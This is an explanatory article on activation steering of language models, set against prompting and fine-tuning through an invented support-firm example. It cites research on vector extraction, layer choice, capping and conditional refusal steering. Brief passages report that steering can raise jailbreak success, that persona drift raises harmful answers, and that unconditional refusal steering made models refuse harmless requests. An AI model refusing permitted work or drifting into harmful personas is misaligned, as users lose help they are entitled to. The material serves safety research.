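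The gap between steering and prompting has narrowed since January 2025. But the steering methods that come closest to prompting need training data, tuning runs or a second network, so they lack much of the simplicity that Goodfire advertised.

### Whether prompting and steering do the same thing

If a prompt and a steering vector change the same quantity inside the model, a deployer could substitute one for the other. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) propose that this quantity is the model's belief in a concept, meaning the probability that the model will answer in line with that concept.

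Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which the odds of a hypothesis depend on its prior odds and on the evidence. Examples in the prompt act as evidence. Steering acts on the prior: if the concept is a direction, and the log-odds rise in proportion to how far the activations lie along it, then adding αv raises the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Together this gives:

log-odds = aα + b + γN^(1−d)

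- α is the steering strength, and a is the shift that one unit of it produces.
- b is the starting point, with no examples and no steering.
- N is the number of examples in the prompt, γ sets how much they count, and d makes each further example count for less.

The model predicts that the effects of steering and examples add up in log-odds, not in probability. With invented values of a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and d = 0.5, nine examples and no steering give log-odds of −3, so the language model shows the behaviour 5 per cent of the time. A steering strength of 1 raises this to 27 per cent, and a strength of 2 to 73 per cent. Reaching 50 per cent takes 36 examples without steering, 16 with a strength of 1 and four with a strength of 2.

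Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. They used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would make a given statement. Each set was built around a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They put up to 128 examples of the persona's answers in the prompt, steered the model at various strengths, then fitted the equation to results at some strengths and used it to predict results at the others. Predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The equation also predicted how many examples it would take before the model adopted the persona, with a correlation of 0.97.

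That is impressive accuracy for an equation with four fitted numbers, but the equation describes only average answers to yes-or-no questions. The prompts contained examples, not written instructions like "keep it short". The relationship did not hold at high steering strengths. Steering usually worked at only one or a few layers, and on some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Three of the authors worked at Goodfire, and their colleague Myra Deng made a stronger claim in the Latent Space interview, calling the two methods formally equivalent "in the limit".

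A prompt and a steering vector can have similar effects on a model's answers without producing identical activations. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt's influence varies from token to token, so a firm that replaces its prompt with a constant vector still has to test the steered model separately.

### A year's costs in an invented example

The prices and working times in this example are invented. Suppose the firm's style instruction is 400 tokens long and the assistant handles a million requests a year. The instruction adds 400 million input tokens a year, which cost $200 at $0.50 per million tokens. For a firm with its own servers, that price represents computing costs.

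Prompt caching reduces the cost of the instruction further. The server stores the intermediate results for the opening text that all requests share and reuses them. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and nearly every request uses the cache, the instruction costs about $20 a year.

A vector would save this money but would cost more to set up. If an engineer costs $600 a day, two days of writing and testing the prompt cost $1,200. Finding the vector, choosing a layer and strength, adapting the serving software and testing the result takes 12 days, plus $300 for computing, or $7,500 in total. The testing includes a safety check, because steering towards traits unrelated to refusing requests can change how often jailbreaks succeed, as Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) show in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*.

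| Invented example | Prompt, no caching | Prompt, with caching | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost | $1,200 | $1,200 | $7,500 |
| Instruction tokens per year | $200 | $20 | $0 |
| Years until the vector is cheaper | 31.5 | 315 | – |

To recover the extra $6,300 within a year, the firm would need 31.5 million requests without caching or 315 million with it. If input tokens cost ten times as much, the vector would pay for itself in about three years without caching, but the firm would probably have changed models by then.

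Shorter answers also save money. Cutting 100 words, or roughly 130 tokens, from each of a million answers a year would save about $200 at a hypothetical price of $1.50 per million output tokens. But the firm saves this money whichever tool shortens the answers, so the saving is a reason to choose steering only if prompting doesn't shorten them enough.

Fine-tuning also has a set-up cost, but afterwards it can be the cheapest of the three to run. Wu and colleagues note in the RePS paper that a LoRA adapter adds no cost per request once the developer has merged it into the weights. A company that serves many adapters from one model cannot merge them, and swapping them takes extra computing. Goodfire's idea of many personas from one model has some economic appeal in that situation, because a vector is small and adding it takes very little computation.

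### When each tool fits

Prompting is the best method to try first when someone can describe the behaviour in words. It works on closed models, the firm can revise a prompt in minutes, and AxBench suggests that prompting benefits more than steering from a more capable model. The firm should begin with "answer in about 120 words", which takes far fewer than 400 tokens. If the average answer length drops far enough and the answers still solve customers' problems, the firm has no reason to steer.

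Fine-tuning suits behaviour that will stay the same for a long time and that the firm can illustrate with many good answers. It is also the right choice for adding new knowledge, as Goodfire conceded, unless the facts change often or are few enough to put in the prompt. If the firm sends many millions of requests, it might also fine-tune the model to follow a long instruction without including it each time.

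Steering needs stronger reasons, since its effect varies between inputs and models and the deployer must be able to change the model's activations. A firm might have such reasons if customers regularly persuade the assistant to ignore its instructions, if the firm wants to give each customer a slider for the level of detail, or if careful prompting achieves only part of the desired change. In the last case, the firm can combine prompting with steering. If the prompt reduces the average answer to 150 words, a weak brevity vector might achieve the remaining reduction, with less risk to the quality of the answers than a vector strong enough to achieve all of it.

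## Finding the direction that carries a behaviour

To shorten its answers by steering, the support firm needs a vector v for h′ = h + αv. It can average the activations of its own examples, pick a feature from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), or train a classifier and derive v from it. If it works from its own examples, it must also choose the layer and token position at which to record activations, and a poor choice can make a behaviour look impossible to steer.

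### Averaging contrasting examples

Contrastive averaging, also known as difference in means, needs two sets of texts, one with the behaviour and one without. Pairs work best, such as a short and a long answer to the same question. An engineer runs every text through the model, records the residual stream at one layer and one token position, averages each set and subtracts:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it)

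This involves no training and takes a single pass through the model per text.

In an invented example with three dimensions, two concise answers have the activations (2, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 2), and two wordy ones have (0, 1, 1) and (2, 1, 1). The means are (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (2, 0, 0). The first number is higher on average in the concise answers, so that difference stays in the vector. The third number varies among the concise answers but averages 1 in both sets, so it cancels out.

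Averaging removes random variation of this kind, but it can't remove a consistent difference between the two sets. Suppose the second number measures politeness, and the concise answers came from hurried staff who left out the greeting. Their activations might then be (2, −1, 0) and (4, −1, 2), with a mean of (3, −1, 1), and v becomes (2, −2, 0). Adding this vector pushes the answers towards rudeness as strongly as towards brevity. Politeness is a confounder, and collecting more answers from the same staff would only estimate the same faulty vector more precisely. The firm has to fix the data, for example by having someone shorten each long answer while keeping its greeting and tone.

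A firm without paired answers can create the contrast with an instruction. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, use 400 general statements, such as "Money can't buy happiness", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half the prompts start with a prefix that evokes the concept, for instance by telling the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. The support firm could use "Answer in as few words as possible" as its prefix. But a prefix also shifts the position of every token after it, and activations reflect position too, so position becomes a confounder.

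The form of the prompts affects the vector even when the behaviour stays the same. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of prompt on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For the same behaviour, different prompt types produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed about equally well overall. The firm should therefore not expect to find a single correct brevity direction. It can still check whether the differences within its pairs point in similar directions, since the thesis found steering more reliable when they did.

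### Choosing a feature from a sparse autoencoder

An SAE supplies a ready-made list of directions, so the firm could get a vector without collecting examples of short and long answers. Someone still has to train the SAE, which takes a lot of text. For its Llama 3 SAE, Goodfire ran a public collection of a million chatbot conversations through the model and stored the activations. It then shuffled the activations to break up runs of related tokens and trained the SAE on them.

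The training text affected how well the features steered the model. When Goodfire trained on web pages, it got interesting features that transferred poorly to chat. A mixture of chat and web text gave more varied features, but more of them were dead or almost never active, and they seemed much less suitable for steering. Goodfire guesses that a feature becomes interpretable before it becomes good for steering, so in a varied dataset of the same size, each feature gets too little training to steer well. A firm that downloads a public SAE for a support assistant should check whether its makers trained it on conversations.

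The features then need labels. Goodfire had Claude label each feature using texts that covered the whole range of its activity, not only the strongest examples. To test a label, Goodfire gave a language model the label and several texts, only one of which activated the feature, and counted how often the model picked that text. In a harder version of the test, the other texts activated features with very similar labels.

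Such tests check whether a label describes the texts that activate a feature, not what happens when someone turns the feature up. Goodfire also found that labelling often failed for the most influential features. Many of these are active on punctuation or on the special tokens that separate turns in a chat, and Claude tended to label them as being about those tokens, missing what they store about the conversation. A feature that controls the length of an answer could well be active on the marker that opens the answer. If so, the firm would not find the feature by searching for "concise".

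Near-duplicates, which Goodfire calls "echo" features, complicate the choice further. They arise naturally from the sparsity loss. Two features with a value of ½ incur the same penalty as one with a value of 1, so merging them would not reduce it. Turning up a single echo usually worked, but suppressing a behaviour often required turning down several. Goodfire suspects that the cause is self-repair, in which the rest of the network restores a suppressed feature but may amplify a strengthened one. A firm that wants shorter answers would probably have more success raising "concise answers" than lowering "detailed explanations".

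A model can also counteract a feature that has been strengthened. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and Servaes (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards an unrelated topic, body positions, while it answered a maths question. They found that the model could correct itself. They link this to features that detect off-topic text, although their SAE covered only one layer and they could not trace the full mechanism. A brevity vector doesn't change the subject, so it may not trigger the same correction.

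### Features that detect and features that produce

A feature that responds to a concept in the input may not make the model produce that concept. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to patterns in the text the model reads, from output features, which change what it writes. They score every feature on both roles.

Both scores use a list of 20 tokens. To make the list, the researchers apply the matrix that normally converts the model's final vector into logits to the feature's direction, and take the 20 tokens with the highest logits. The feature would promote these tokens if it acted directly on the output. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that also appear in the list.

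For the output score, the researchers turn the feature up sharply while the model processes a neutral phrase, "In my experience,", and look at its predictions for the next token. They find the token from the list that now ranks highest, and combine its probability p with its rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens:

output score ≈ (1 − r/V) · p

The exact score subtracts the same quantity for the unsteered model, where it is close to zero after a neutral phrase. The calculation needs one pass through the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

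One feature in layer 8 responded to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. At moderate strengths it had no useful effect on a sentence beginning "She saw a", and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At the right strength, it led the model to produce a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

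Few features scored high on both measures. In the two Gemma 2 models that Arad and colleagues examined, input features dominated the first half of the layers and output features dominated the last third. Features in the layers between scored low on both measures. Dropping every feature with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60 per cent of them and improved the average result of steering with the rest, whereas dropping the same number at random made no significant difference.

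This explains part of the poor SAE result in AxBench, the Stanford comparison of steering with prompting and fine-tuning. With a threshold of 0.1, Arad and colleagues scored 0.55 at layer 20 of the 9B model and 0.47 at layer 31, compared with 0.19 and 0.14 in AxBench, which they describe as a two- to threefold improvement. However, their own SAE steering scored 0.29 and 0.39 before any filtering, so the output score accounts for only part of the gain, and prompting still scored much higher, at 1.07. Filtering also doesn't help a firm if the behaviour it wants depends on a feature that was filtered out.

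The output score suits topics better than styles because it is higher for features that make particular tokens likely. A feature that makes the model write the word "briefly" could score well without shortening its answers. To find a feature for length, the firm has to generate answers with each candidate feature and count the words.

With labelled examples, a firm could instead rank features by how closely their activity tracks the behaviour, and steer with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the top-ranked features were not the best choice. One reason may be that SAEs often split a concept among several similar features. Features with directions close to that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours could improve on the ranking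 alone. AxBench's result for features chosen by how well they detect a concept was consistent with these findings.

### Whether single neurons would do

Goodfire's Nick Cammarata claims that most neurons each represent one central concept. If this holds, engineers could look for something to steer without training an SAE. In passages quoted by thezvi, he estimates from preliminary audits of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of neuron "poles" have one main function, often alongside minor related ones. About 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

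Cammarata argues that researchers, himself included, saw a random mixture of meanings in neurons whose meanings had grown gradually. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would conclude that the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

Some staff at OpenAI called the work historic, while several interpretability researchers thought it merely fine. thezvi objects that the 90 per cent figure is not comparable with an earlier figure of 1.7 per cent, so the apparent leap is misleading.

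For steering, how narrow the neurons are matters more than the exact percentage. One of Cammarata's example neurons tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. He expects neurons in larger models to be even narrower, and thinks a behaviour such as deception is built from many smaller parts. If brevity is also built this way, no single neuron will control it, and adjusting a few hundred neurons together amounts to steering with a vector. Single neurons are more promising for narrow faults, such as the misjudged drinks that Goodfire corrected by turning up one neuron.

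### Learning the direction from labelled examples

Supervised methods use the same kind of examples as contrastive averaging but train a predictor on them. An engineer labels each recorded activation 1 if the text shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, then fits a function that predicts the label from h. With linear or logistic regression, the engineer scales the learned weights to a standard length and uses them as the steering vector.

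A recursive feature machine (RFM) uses a non-linear function f and derives the vector from its gradients. The gradient ∇f(h) is the direction in which the prediction rises fastest from the point h. The RFM turns each gradient into a matrix by multiplying it with its own transpose, then averages these matrices over all examples:

M = average of ∇f(h) ∇f(h)ᵀ

It fits f again, this time giving more weight to the directions that are important in M, and repeats the cycle several times. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the prediction changes most on average. For example, two made-up gradients, (2, 0) and (1, 1), give a matrix with rows (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), whose top eigenvector is about (0.97, 0.23). An eigenvector can point either way, so the firm would have to check which sign makes answers shorter.

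The main study of the method is Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues' *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which appeared in *Science* on 19 February 2026. The researchers looked for 512 concepts in five classes. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* gives examples of each: fears (marriage, buttons), experts (medievalist), moods (boastful), fondness for places (Boston, Kuala Lumpur) and personas (Ada Lovelace). For a concept such as "conspiracy theorist", the researchers used 100 related prompts and 100 unrelated ones. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one Nvidia A100 processor.

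The study covers language models, reasoning models and vision-language models, which also accept images. When the researchers strengthened the "conspiracy theorist" concept in a vision-language model, it explained the "Blue Marble" photograph of Earth as a conspiracy theorist would. The researchers used only open models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, because they could not test the method on closed models like Claude.

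The concept vectors also transferred well between human languages, and UC San Diego says the method worked in languages including Chinese and Hindi. A firm whose customers speak several languages might therefore need examples in only one, though it would have to measure the result in each. MIT News lists brevity among the concepts the method can strengthen, but gives no figures for answer length.

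Beaglehole and colleagues compared the RFM with simpler methods by steering two models to translate programs from Python to JavaScript. GPT-4o rated the translations from 1 to 5. The RFM did best, followed by the two kinds of regression, and difference in means did worse. The researchers also ran 15 of the top-rated programs. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the other needed one extra bracket removed. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well.

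AxBench ranked the simple methods in the opposite order, with difference in means well ahead of vectors taken from a linear probe. Among other differences between the experiments, AxBench added its vectors at one layer and tested whether a topic appeared in the answer, whereas Beaglehole and colleagues added theirs at nearly every layer. Neither result settles which method would work better for brevity. Difference in means takes very little effort, so the firm may as well compute it first as a baseline for the RFM.

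Labels can be values on a scale as well as 0 or 1. Beaglehole and colleagues trained an RFM on Amazon reviews of household appliances, using their ratings of one to five stars as labels. They could then vary the steering strength to make a model write moderately positive or negative reviews as well as extreme ones. The support firm could label each old answer with its word count instead of drawing an arbitrary line between short and long.

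A typical weakness of supervised methods is that the predictor uses whatever separates the examples. If every long answer in the data ends with "Is there anything else I can help you with?", a classifier can be perfectly accurate by detecting that sentence, and the resulting vector may do little more than remove it. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a vector will steer. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, RFM detectors averaged at least 99.8 per cent accuracy across the layers of four models on a set of maths problems, and between 78 and 92 per cent on a set of jailbreaks, but these figures measure only detection.

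Beaglehole and colleagues find it surprising that a direction learned for detection can also steer a model. The direction that best separates two groups of points can differ from the direction that moves a point from one group to its counterpart in the other. English and Chinese, for example, are easy to tell apart because they use different characters, yet the direction that separates them also makes a model answer in the other language. The researchers consider it an open question why the two directions so often coincide in language models.

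### Which token to read

A 50-token prompt has 50 positions where an activation can be recorded at each layer. Researchers often use one of the last positions, because by then attention has combined information from the whole prompt. In a chat model, the last tokens are formatting tokens that are the same in every prompt, which also keeps differences in wording out of the comparison.

The choice of token matters a great deal. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the test of 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B, using RFMs and changing only the token. Every prompt ends with the same four tokens: a marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The table shows the percentage of concepts the researchers steered successfully for each token.

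| Token | Average | Moods | Fears | Places | Personas | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 61.3 | 72.5 | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 |
| "assistant" | 26.6 | 78.8 | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 |
| Closing marker | 49.3 | 99.0 | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 |
| Line break | 39.9 | 96.9 | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 78.2 | 99.0 | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 |

The *Science* study always took its vectors from the closing marker. On this model, about nine in ten fears seemed unsteerable with that choice, but most of those responded when the vector came from the token two places earlier. Radhakrishnan is an author of both studies, so the correction comes from the same research group.

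No single token was best for every class, and choosing one of four tokens at each of 32 layers gives 4³² possible combinations, too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore use the model's attention weights to choose the token at each layer, taking whichever of the four has the most attention weight on the prefix that evokes the concept. This method produced the average of 78.2 per cent in the last row.

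Changing the labels produced a larger gain. A prefix about being afraid of snakes has a large effect on the answer to "What is your greatest fear?" and little on the answer to "What color is the sky?", but ordinary labelling gives both prompts a 1. The new method labels each prompt with the amount of attention to the prefix, so prompts on which the prefix had little effect count for less. The full method steered about 95 per cent of the concepts.

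The method measures attention to a prefix, so it needs examples generated with an instruction. It would not work on old conversations that the firm has only sorted by length.

These results also call for some caution about Beaglehole and colleagues' finding that newer and larger models are more steerable. If the choice of token can move the result for a whole class of concepts from 10 to 75 per cent, a comparison between models may partly reflect how well a fixed token suits each one. AxBench, which used different methods, found hardly any difference in steering scores between models with 2 and 9 billion weights.

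### Which layer to steer

Researchers have often chosen the layer where they add a vector by convention or by trying several. A vector added very early must pass through many non-linear layers, while one added very late leaves the model few layers to turn a general tendency into a well-formed answer.

Davarmanesh and colleagues estimate where a concept is present by counting, at each layer, how often the chosen token attends to the prefix significantly more than expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, the counts were highest between layers 5 and 20 and close to zero in the first and last layers, which agrees with the common advice to steer small models at their middle layers. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, the relevant layers were mostly towards the start, with a second group near the end for places and personas. In two larger Qwen models, they were towards the end. The layers that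 work in one model are therefore a poor guide to which will work in another, even within the same family.

Steering can also use many layers at once, each with its own vector. In a test with 25 concepts, the 8B model responded best when the researchers steered every layer except the first, which they had left out because it made the strength hard to tune. The 70B model did best with around 70 layers, but steering about half of its layers worked nearly as well. When the researchers could steer only some layers, choosing those with the highest counts worked much better than choosing those with the lowest.

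SAE features differ in that Arad and colleagues found output features mainly in the last third of the layers. This is partly because their score picks out features that promote particular words, and the later layers determine which word comes next. Brevity is a property of the whole answer, so the middle layers are a more natural place to start looking for it.

The firm can find out which layer works best for its own model with little computation. One pass through the model computes the activations at every layer, so the same set of examples yields a candidate vector for each layer. Activations tend to get longer in later layers, so the firm should scale each vector to the typical activation length at its layer before comparing them. It might then steer at one layer at a time on 50 questions that it did not use to build the vectors. In an invented example, answers average 208 words when the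 firm steers at layer 6, 149 at layer 14, 163 at layer 20 and 204 at layer 28. The firm would then develop the layer 14 vector further, provided that the shorter answers still contain the instructions customers need to fix their routers.

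## Setting the strength and running the steered model

The support firm now has a brevity vector for layer 14. It has to decide how to apply the vector and how strongly, then run the steered model on a server that handles many customers' requests at once.

### Adding, removing and clamping

Suppose the model's activation for one token is h = (3, 4, 0) and the brevity direction is v = (1, 0, 0). The length of h is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the length of v is 1. The amount of brevity in h is v · h = 3. The 4 stands for everything else in the activation, such as the customer's problem with the router.

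Addition, h′ = h + αv, shifts every token's activation h by the same amount. If h = (3, 4, 0) and v = (1, 0, 0), a strength α of 2 gives (5, 4, 0), with a length of 6.4, and a strength of 10 gives (13, 4, 0), with a length of 13.6.

Removal subtracts whatever amount of v is present:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

This turns h into (0, 4, 0) and needs no strength setting. It suits a deployer who wants to stop a behaviour, though removal is also a large change if the model's normal level is far from zero.

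The same formula can clean a steering vector before use. The firm's hurried staff produced the faulty vector (2, −2, 0), which mixed brevity with rudeness. Removing the politeness direction (0, 1, 0) from it leaves (2, 0, 0). Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues tested this kind of repair on ten concepts from AxBench in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026). When they took about 90 per cent of the examples from one topic, the score of an averaged vector fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the known topic direction raised it to 0.583.

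A firm often doesn't know what has contaminated its vector. Xenos and colleagues' own method therefore compares examples of the wanted concept with examples of several others, and keeps only the directions along which the wanted concept varies more. It scored 0.543 without topic labels, and using five to ten other concepts gave most of the benefit.

Clamping sets the amount of v to a fixed target t:

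h′ = h + (t − v · h)v

With t = 5, h becomes (5, 4, 0). For an SAE feature with value z, the software adds (t − z) times the feature's column of the decoder D to h. Clamping sets the feature to the same value in every token, so it can lower the value in some tokens and raise it in others.

### Capping and the Assistant Axis

Capping changes an activation only when it lies outside a chosen range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to keep chat models in their usual helpful persona. They had three open-weight models play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each character. They subtracted the average over all fully played characters from the average for the model's ordinary persona. The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it measures how close the model is to its default behaviour.

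The models stayed near that default in conversations about coding and writing. They drifted away from it when simulated users talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own nature. Harmful answers were more likely after drift, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52 between a model's position on the axis and its later rate of harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor τ on the amount of v:

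h′ = h − v · min(v · h − τ, 0)

With v · h = 3 and τ = 5, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and gives (5, 4, 0). If v · h is already 7, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. Replacing "min" with "max" makes τ an upper limit on v · h instead of a lower one.

The table applies each operation to h and to a second invented activation, (7, 1, 0), which already contains a lot of brevity.

| Operation | (3, 4, 0) becomes | (7, 1, 0) becomes |
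|---|---|---|
| Add v with strength 2 | (5, 4, 0) | (9, 1, 0) |
| Remove v | (0, 4, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Clamp v to 5 | (5, 4, 0) | (5, 1, 0) |
| Set a floor of 5 | (5, 4, 0) | (7, 1, 0) |

Lu and colleagues set the floor at the 25th percentile of 912,000 recorded values, which was also close to the average for the ordinary persona. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so they capped layers 46 to 53 of the 64 in Qwen 3 32B and layers 56 to 71 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. On 1,100 prompts designed to make the models adopt a harmful persona, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent. Scores on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the floor, so the benefit on new prompts will probably be somewhat smaller.

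A floor may also work only in the language used to calibrate it. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) found that Lu and colleagues' English-calibrated floors for Qwen 3 32B did not transfer to other languages. If a language's normal activations lie below the English floor, the cap changes them even when the model is behaving normally.

Capping is attractive for the support firm because some answers are already short. Adding a brevity vector would shift the activations even for "Yes, we are open on Sundays", whereas a floor on their brevity component would change them only if that component were too low. The firm would have to calibrate the floor separately for each language it supports.

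### Steering only when a condition is met

The firm may want to shorten most answers but leave installation instructions at full length. This requires steering that depends on the subject of the request. Goodfire's Ember offered something similar for jailbreaks, and Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, published a general method:

h′ = h + f(s) · αv

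Besides the steering vector v, the method needs a condition vector c, which represents a kind of request. The software projects h onto c and computes s, the cosine similarity between h and that projection. The function f is 1 if s exceeds a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise.

Let c = (0, 1, 0) stand for installation questions and let θ be 0.7. The projection of (3, 4, 0) onto c is (0, 4, 0), and the cosine similarity between the two vectors is 16 / (5 × 4) = 0.8, so the condition is met. For (4, 1, 0) the similarity is 0.24, so it is not. The firm wants to steer everything except installation questions, which the software does if the comparison is reversed.

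Lee, Padhi and colleagues tested the method on refusals. They built a condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and harmless counterparts, and a refusal vector from pairs of refusing and complying answers. They then used a search to choose the layer, the threshold and the direction of the comparison. For Hermes 2 Pro, the software checked the condition at layer 7 and, once a prompt met it, added the refusal vector for the rest of the answer.

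Without steering, Hermes 2 Pro refused 19.3 per cent of harmful prompts and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Conditional steering raised these figures to 83.3 and 2.4 per cent. Adding the refusal vector unconditionally made models refuse harmless requests too, including a request to name two countries that use the euro.

The researchers could also combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Restricting a model to one subject worked better when that subject was very different from the others. This is a concern for the firm because installing and repairing a router involve much of the same vocabulary. A condition vector may separate the two poorly, and the firm would then cut instructions that customers need.

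### Why only some strengths work

The effect of a strength of 2 depends on the size of the activation. Adding 2 along the first axis turns the activation (3, 4, 0) by 14 degrees. The same addition turns (30, 40, 0), which is ten times as long in the same direction, by less than 2 degrees, giving (32, 40, 0). The later layers then receive almost the same input as they would without steering, so the next-token probabilities barely change and the answer stays the same length.

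Very strong steering weakens the other information each block receives. The model rescales the vector to a standard length before each block, so each number's size relative to the vector's length matters most. In (3, 4, 0), the second number is 80 per cent of the length. Steering the first number at a strength of 2 gives (5, 4, 0), where the second number is 62 per cent of the length, and a strength of 10 gives (13, 4, 0), where it is 29 per cent. If the second number represents the customer's question, the block receives a strong signal to be brief and a weak one about what to answer. Each odd token the model then writes becomes part of its input for the next, and it can end up repeating the same phrase over and over.

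When steering goes wrong, other problems often appear before the text becomes garbled. In Goodfire's pirate experiment, the answers contained factual errors while they still read well. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant end of the axis, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose. Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, and in one answer it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

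To make strengths comparable, Xenos and colleagues express them as a fraction of the activation's length:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v

With α = 0.4, the software adds 2 to the first number in (3, 4, 0) and 20 to the first number in (30, 40, 0), which turns both vectors by the same angle. Without this scaling, the same strength might have no effect at one layer and ruin the text at another.

Relative strengths still do not give the firm a universal setting. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) collected steered answers from several models and counted each as a success if it was coherent, responded to the prompt and included the desired concept. Success was sensitive to the method, model, prompt, concept and strength. The paper also trained a predictor on how steering changes the activations and used it to choose better settings.

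Without such a predictor, the firm has to try a range of strengths. In an invented trial at layer 14, answers average 217 words at a relative strength of 0.02, 149 at 0.1 and 121 at 0.15. At 0.2 they average 94 words, but one in eight leaves out a step. At 0.4 the assistant repeats "Restart the router" until it reaches the length limit. The firm would look more closely at strengths around 0.15 and read answers from just above that range to see what the first failures look like.

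### Angle and length

A single strength setting changes both the direction and the length of the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated these two effects in seven models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. They trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes that used only an activation's direction did about as well as probes that used the whole vector, while those that used only its length did little better than guessing.

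If the concept is in the direction, it seems natural to rotate the activation towards v and keep its length fixed. Aparin and Gaintseva write a general version of this operation as:

h′ = βr(γv + √(1 − γ²) w)

- r is the original length of h.
- γ is the cosine of the angle between h′ and v, so a higher γ means stronger steering.
- w is the direction of the part of h that is at right angles to v, here (0, 1, 0).
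- β scales the length, and β = 1 leaves it unchanged.

For h = (3, 4, 0), γ starts at 0.6. Rotating to γ = 0.8 with β = 1 gives (4, 3, 0), which still has a length of 5. Adding 2.33v reaches the same angle but leaves the second component at 4, giving (5.33, 4, 0), which has a length of 6.67.

The difference became important with strong steering. Rotation at a fixed length raised perplexity, a measure that increases when a model assigns lower probabilities to ordinary text, much more than addition to the same angle. It also lowered scores more on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. At γ = 0.7, allowing the rotated vector to grow by 20 per cent reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, while changing the strength of the intended behaviour by no more than about 2.5 percentage points.

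Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for the other information the model needs, though they did not test this directly. Another possible explanation is that later layers add their output to the vector at its actual length, so the same output changes the direction of a shorter vector more.

Rotation still produced the best results on the intended behaviour at moderate strengths. It can give each token exactly the same angle, which a constant addition cannot. Heyman and Vandeputte also adjust the strength for each token, but learn the adjustment by imitating a prompt.

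The experiments steered each model at only one layer, three quarters of the way through, and used only vectors from averaged contrasts. They did not establish a rule for choosing β. The safest lesson for the firm is to record both the angle and the length when it tries different strengths, because two settings that produce equally short answers may damage the rest of the text by different amounts.

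### Steering along a curve

Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. Dan Balsam of Goodfire says this is why only a narrow range of strengths works. The model arranges the days of the week on a circle, for example, and a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes far from it. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart, so Monday and Thursday are about 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the line between them is then only 22 per cent as far from the centre as the days are.

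Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a research post of May 2026, describes steering along a manifold (here, a curved line or surface in activation space) instead of a straight line. Wurgaft and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day comes five days after Sunday?", recorded the average activation for each answer and fitted a closed curve through the seven averages. Moving the activation along this curve avoided the jumps and stray words that straight-line steering had produced.

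They also worked in the opposite direction, searching for activations that would produce the desired sequence of output probabilities, without using the fitted curve. The activations they found traced nearly the same curve, which they interpret as evidence that the geometry of the activations corresponds to the geometry of the behaviour. They found similar structure for months, letters and ages, and in a video model that predicts the position of a car on a hill.

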